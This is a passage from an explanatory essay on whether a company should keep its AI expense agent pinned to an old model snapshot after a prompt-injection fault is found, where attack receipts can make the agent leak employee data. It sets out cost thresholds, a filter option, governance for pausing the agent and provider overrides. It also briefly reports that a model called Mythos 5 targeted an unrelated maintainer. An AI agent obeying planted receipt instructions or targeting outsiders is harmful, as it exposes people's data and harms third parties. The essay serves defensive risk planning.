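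### One claim in 8,000

If the only choice is between staying on the old snapshot and switching, a simple calculation can help. Suppose one leak would cost the company $50,000 and switching would cost $12,400: $4,800 for testing and programming, $2,000 to rerun the 2,000 early claims on the new version, and $5,600 for people to review the 140 results that change.

Let *p* be the share of claims on which the fault strikes, *N* the number of claims left, *H* the harm each time and *C* the cost of switching. Staying on the old version costs *p* × *N* × *H* on average, so switching pays if

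p > C / (N × H) = 12,400 / (2,000 × 50,000) = 0.000124.

This threshold is about 1 claim in 8,000. At that rate, the company would expect 0.25 leaks in the rest of the review, and switching would still be worth the money. The threshold rises as fewer claims remain. With only 500 claims left and the same cost, the fault would have to affect about 1 claim in 2,000 to justify switching.

This calculation assumes that the new snapshot removes the whole fault and adds no new ones. If the snapshot stops only 80% of attacks and its own mistakes cost another $2,000, the threshold becomes (12,400 + 2,000) / (0.8 × 2,000 × 50,000), or about 1 claim in 5,600. That doesn't change the decision much unless the fault is very rare.

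Adding a third option matters more. Suppose the company can't block outside email for long because the agent has to request invoices from hotels, but a $1,500 filter would catch nine attack receipts out of ten. These are the expected costs, with a new snapshot that removes the fault completely:

| The fault strikes | Stay | Add the filter | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 claim in 100,000 | $1,000 | $1,600 | $12,400 |
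| 1 claim in 10,000 | $10,000 | $2,500 | $12,400 |
| 1 claim in 1,000 | $100,000 | $11,500 | $12,400 |
| 1 claim in 200 | $500,000 | $51,500 | $12,400 |

The filter is the cheapest choice for any rate between about 1 in 60,000 and 1 in 900, so for a wide range of faults the company should keep its pin and use the filter.

The company doesn't know *p*. It found no leak in the first 2,000 claims, but a fault that affected 1 claim in 670 would still have a 5% chance of not showing up in that many. To rule out a rate of 1 in 8,000 with the same confidence, the company would need about 24,000 claims without a leak, six times as many as the whole review contains. *p* can also change. It may have been almost zero before the researcher's announcement, but one dishonest employee who reads about the method could send ten attack receipts in a week. The company should work out what would happen if somebody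 tried the attack, and give less weight to how rarely anyone has tried it so far.

An average can also hide a rare but very large loss. A leak that costs $50,000 on average might cost $5 million one time in a hundred and very little otherwise. A large company can treat that risk as equivalent to a certain $50,000 loss, but a small one may not survive losing $5 million.

### Harm to people outside the contract

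The biggest omission is harm that the company doesn't pay for. The $50,000 may cover its lawyers and its letters to staff, but not the evenings that 300 employees spend dealing with their banks. If we value that trouble at $500 per employee, the harm from one leak rises to $200,000 and the threshold falls to about 1 claim in 32,000. The employees can at least complain to their employer, but the maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted had no connection with AISI or Anthropic, and an estimate that counted only harm to those two would have left him out.

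Some harms therefore shouldn't be part of such a calculation. If a fault could injure somebody, help a criminal attack strangers or expose data that nobody can make private again, the company should keep the agent paused until a patch has passed its tests, even if the calculation favors continuing. Treating expense claims equally doesn't justify that risk, and money can make up for 2,000 late reimbursements.

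Anyone on duty should be able to pause the agent without asking permission. The person named in the release record and someone responsible for security should decide together when to resume it. The manager who has promised to finish by November 20 should not make that decision. The company should also tell the employees whose data was at risk, since they may know of harms that nobody at head office has thought of.

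The provider has to decide whether to override a pin when a fault endangers the public, because it can see attacks on many customers while each customer sees only its own. A company whose expense agent works well has little reason to give up a snapshot that attackers are using to break into hospital systems elsewhere. OpenAI's power to shorten its notice for safety reasons is justified in such a case, provided it names the danger and doesn't use the exception to save money. If a fault threatens only one customer's own work, the provider should publish a dated fix and leave the pinned version available, because the customer knows better how much a change partway through would disrupt that work.
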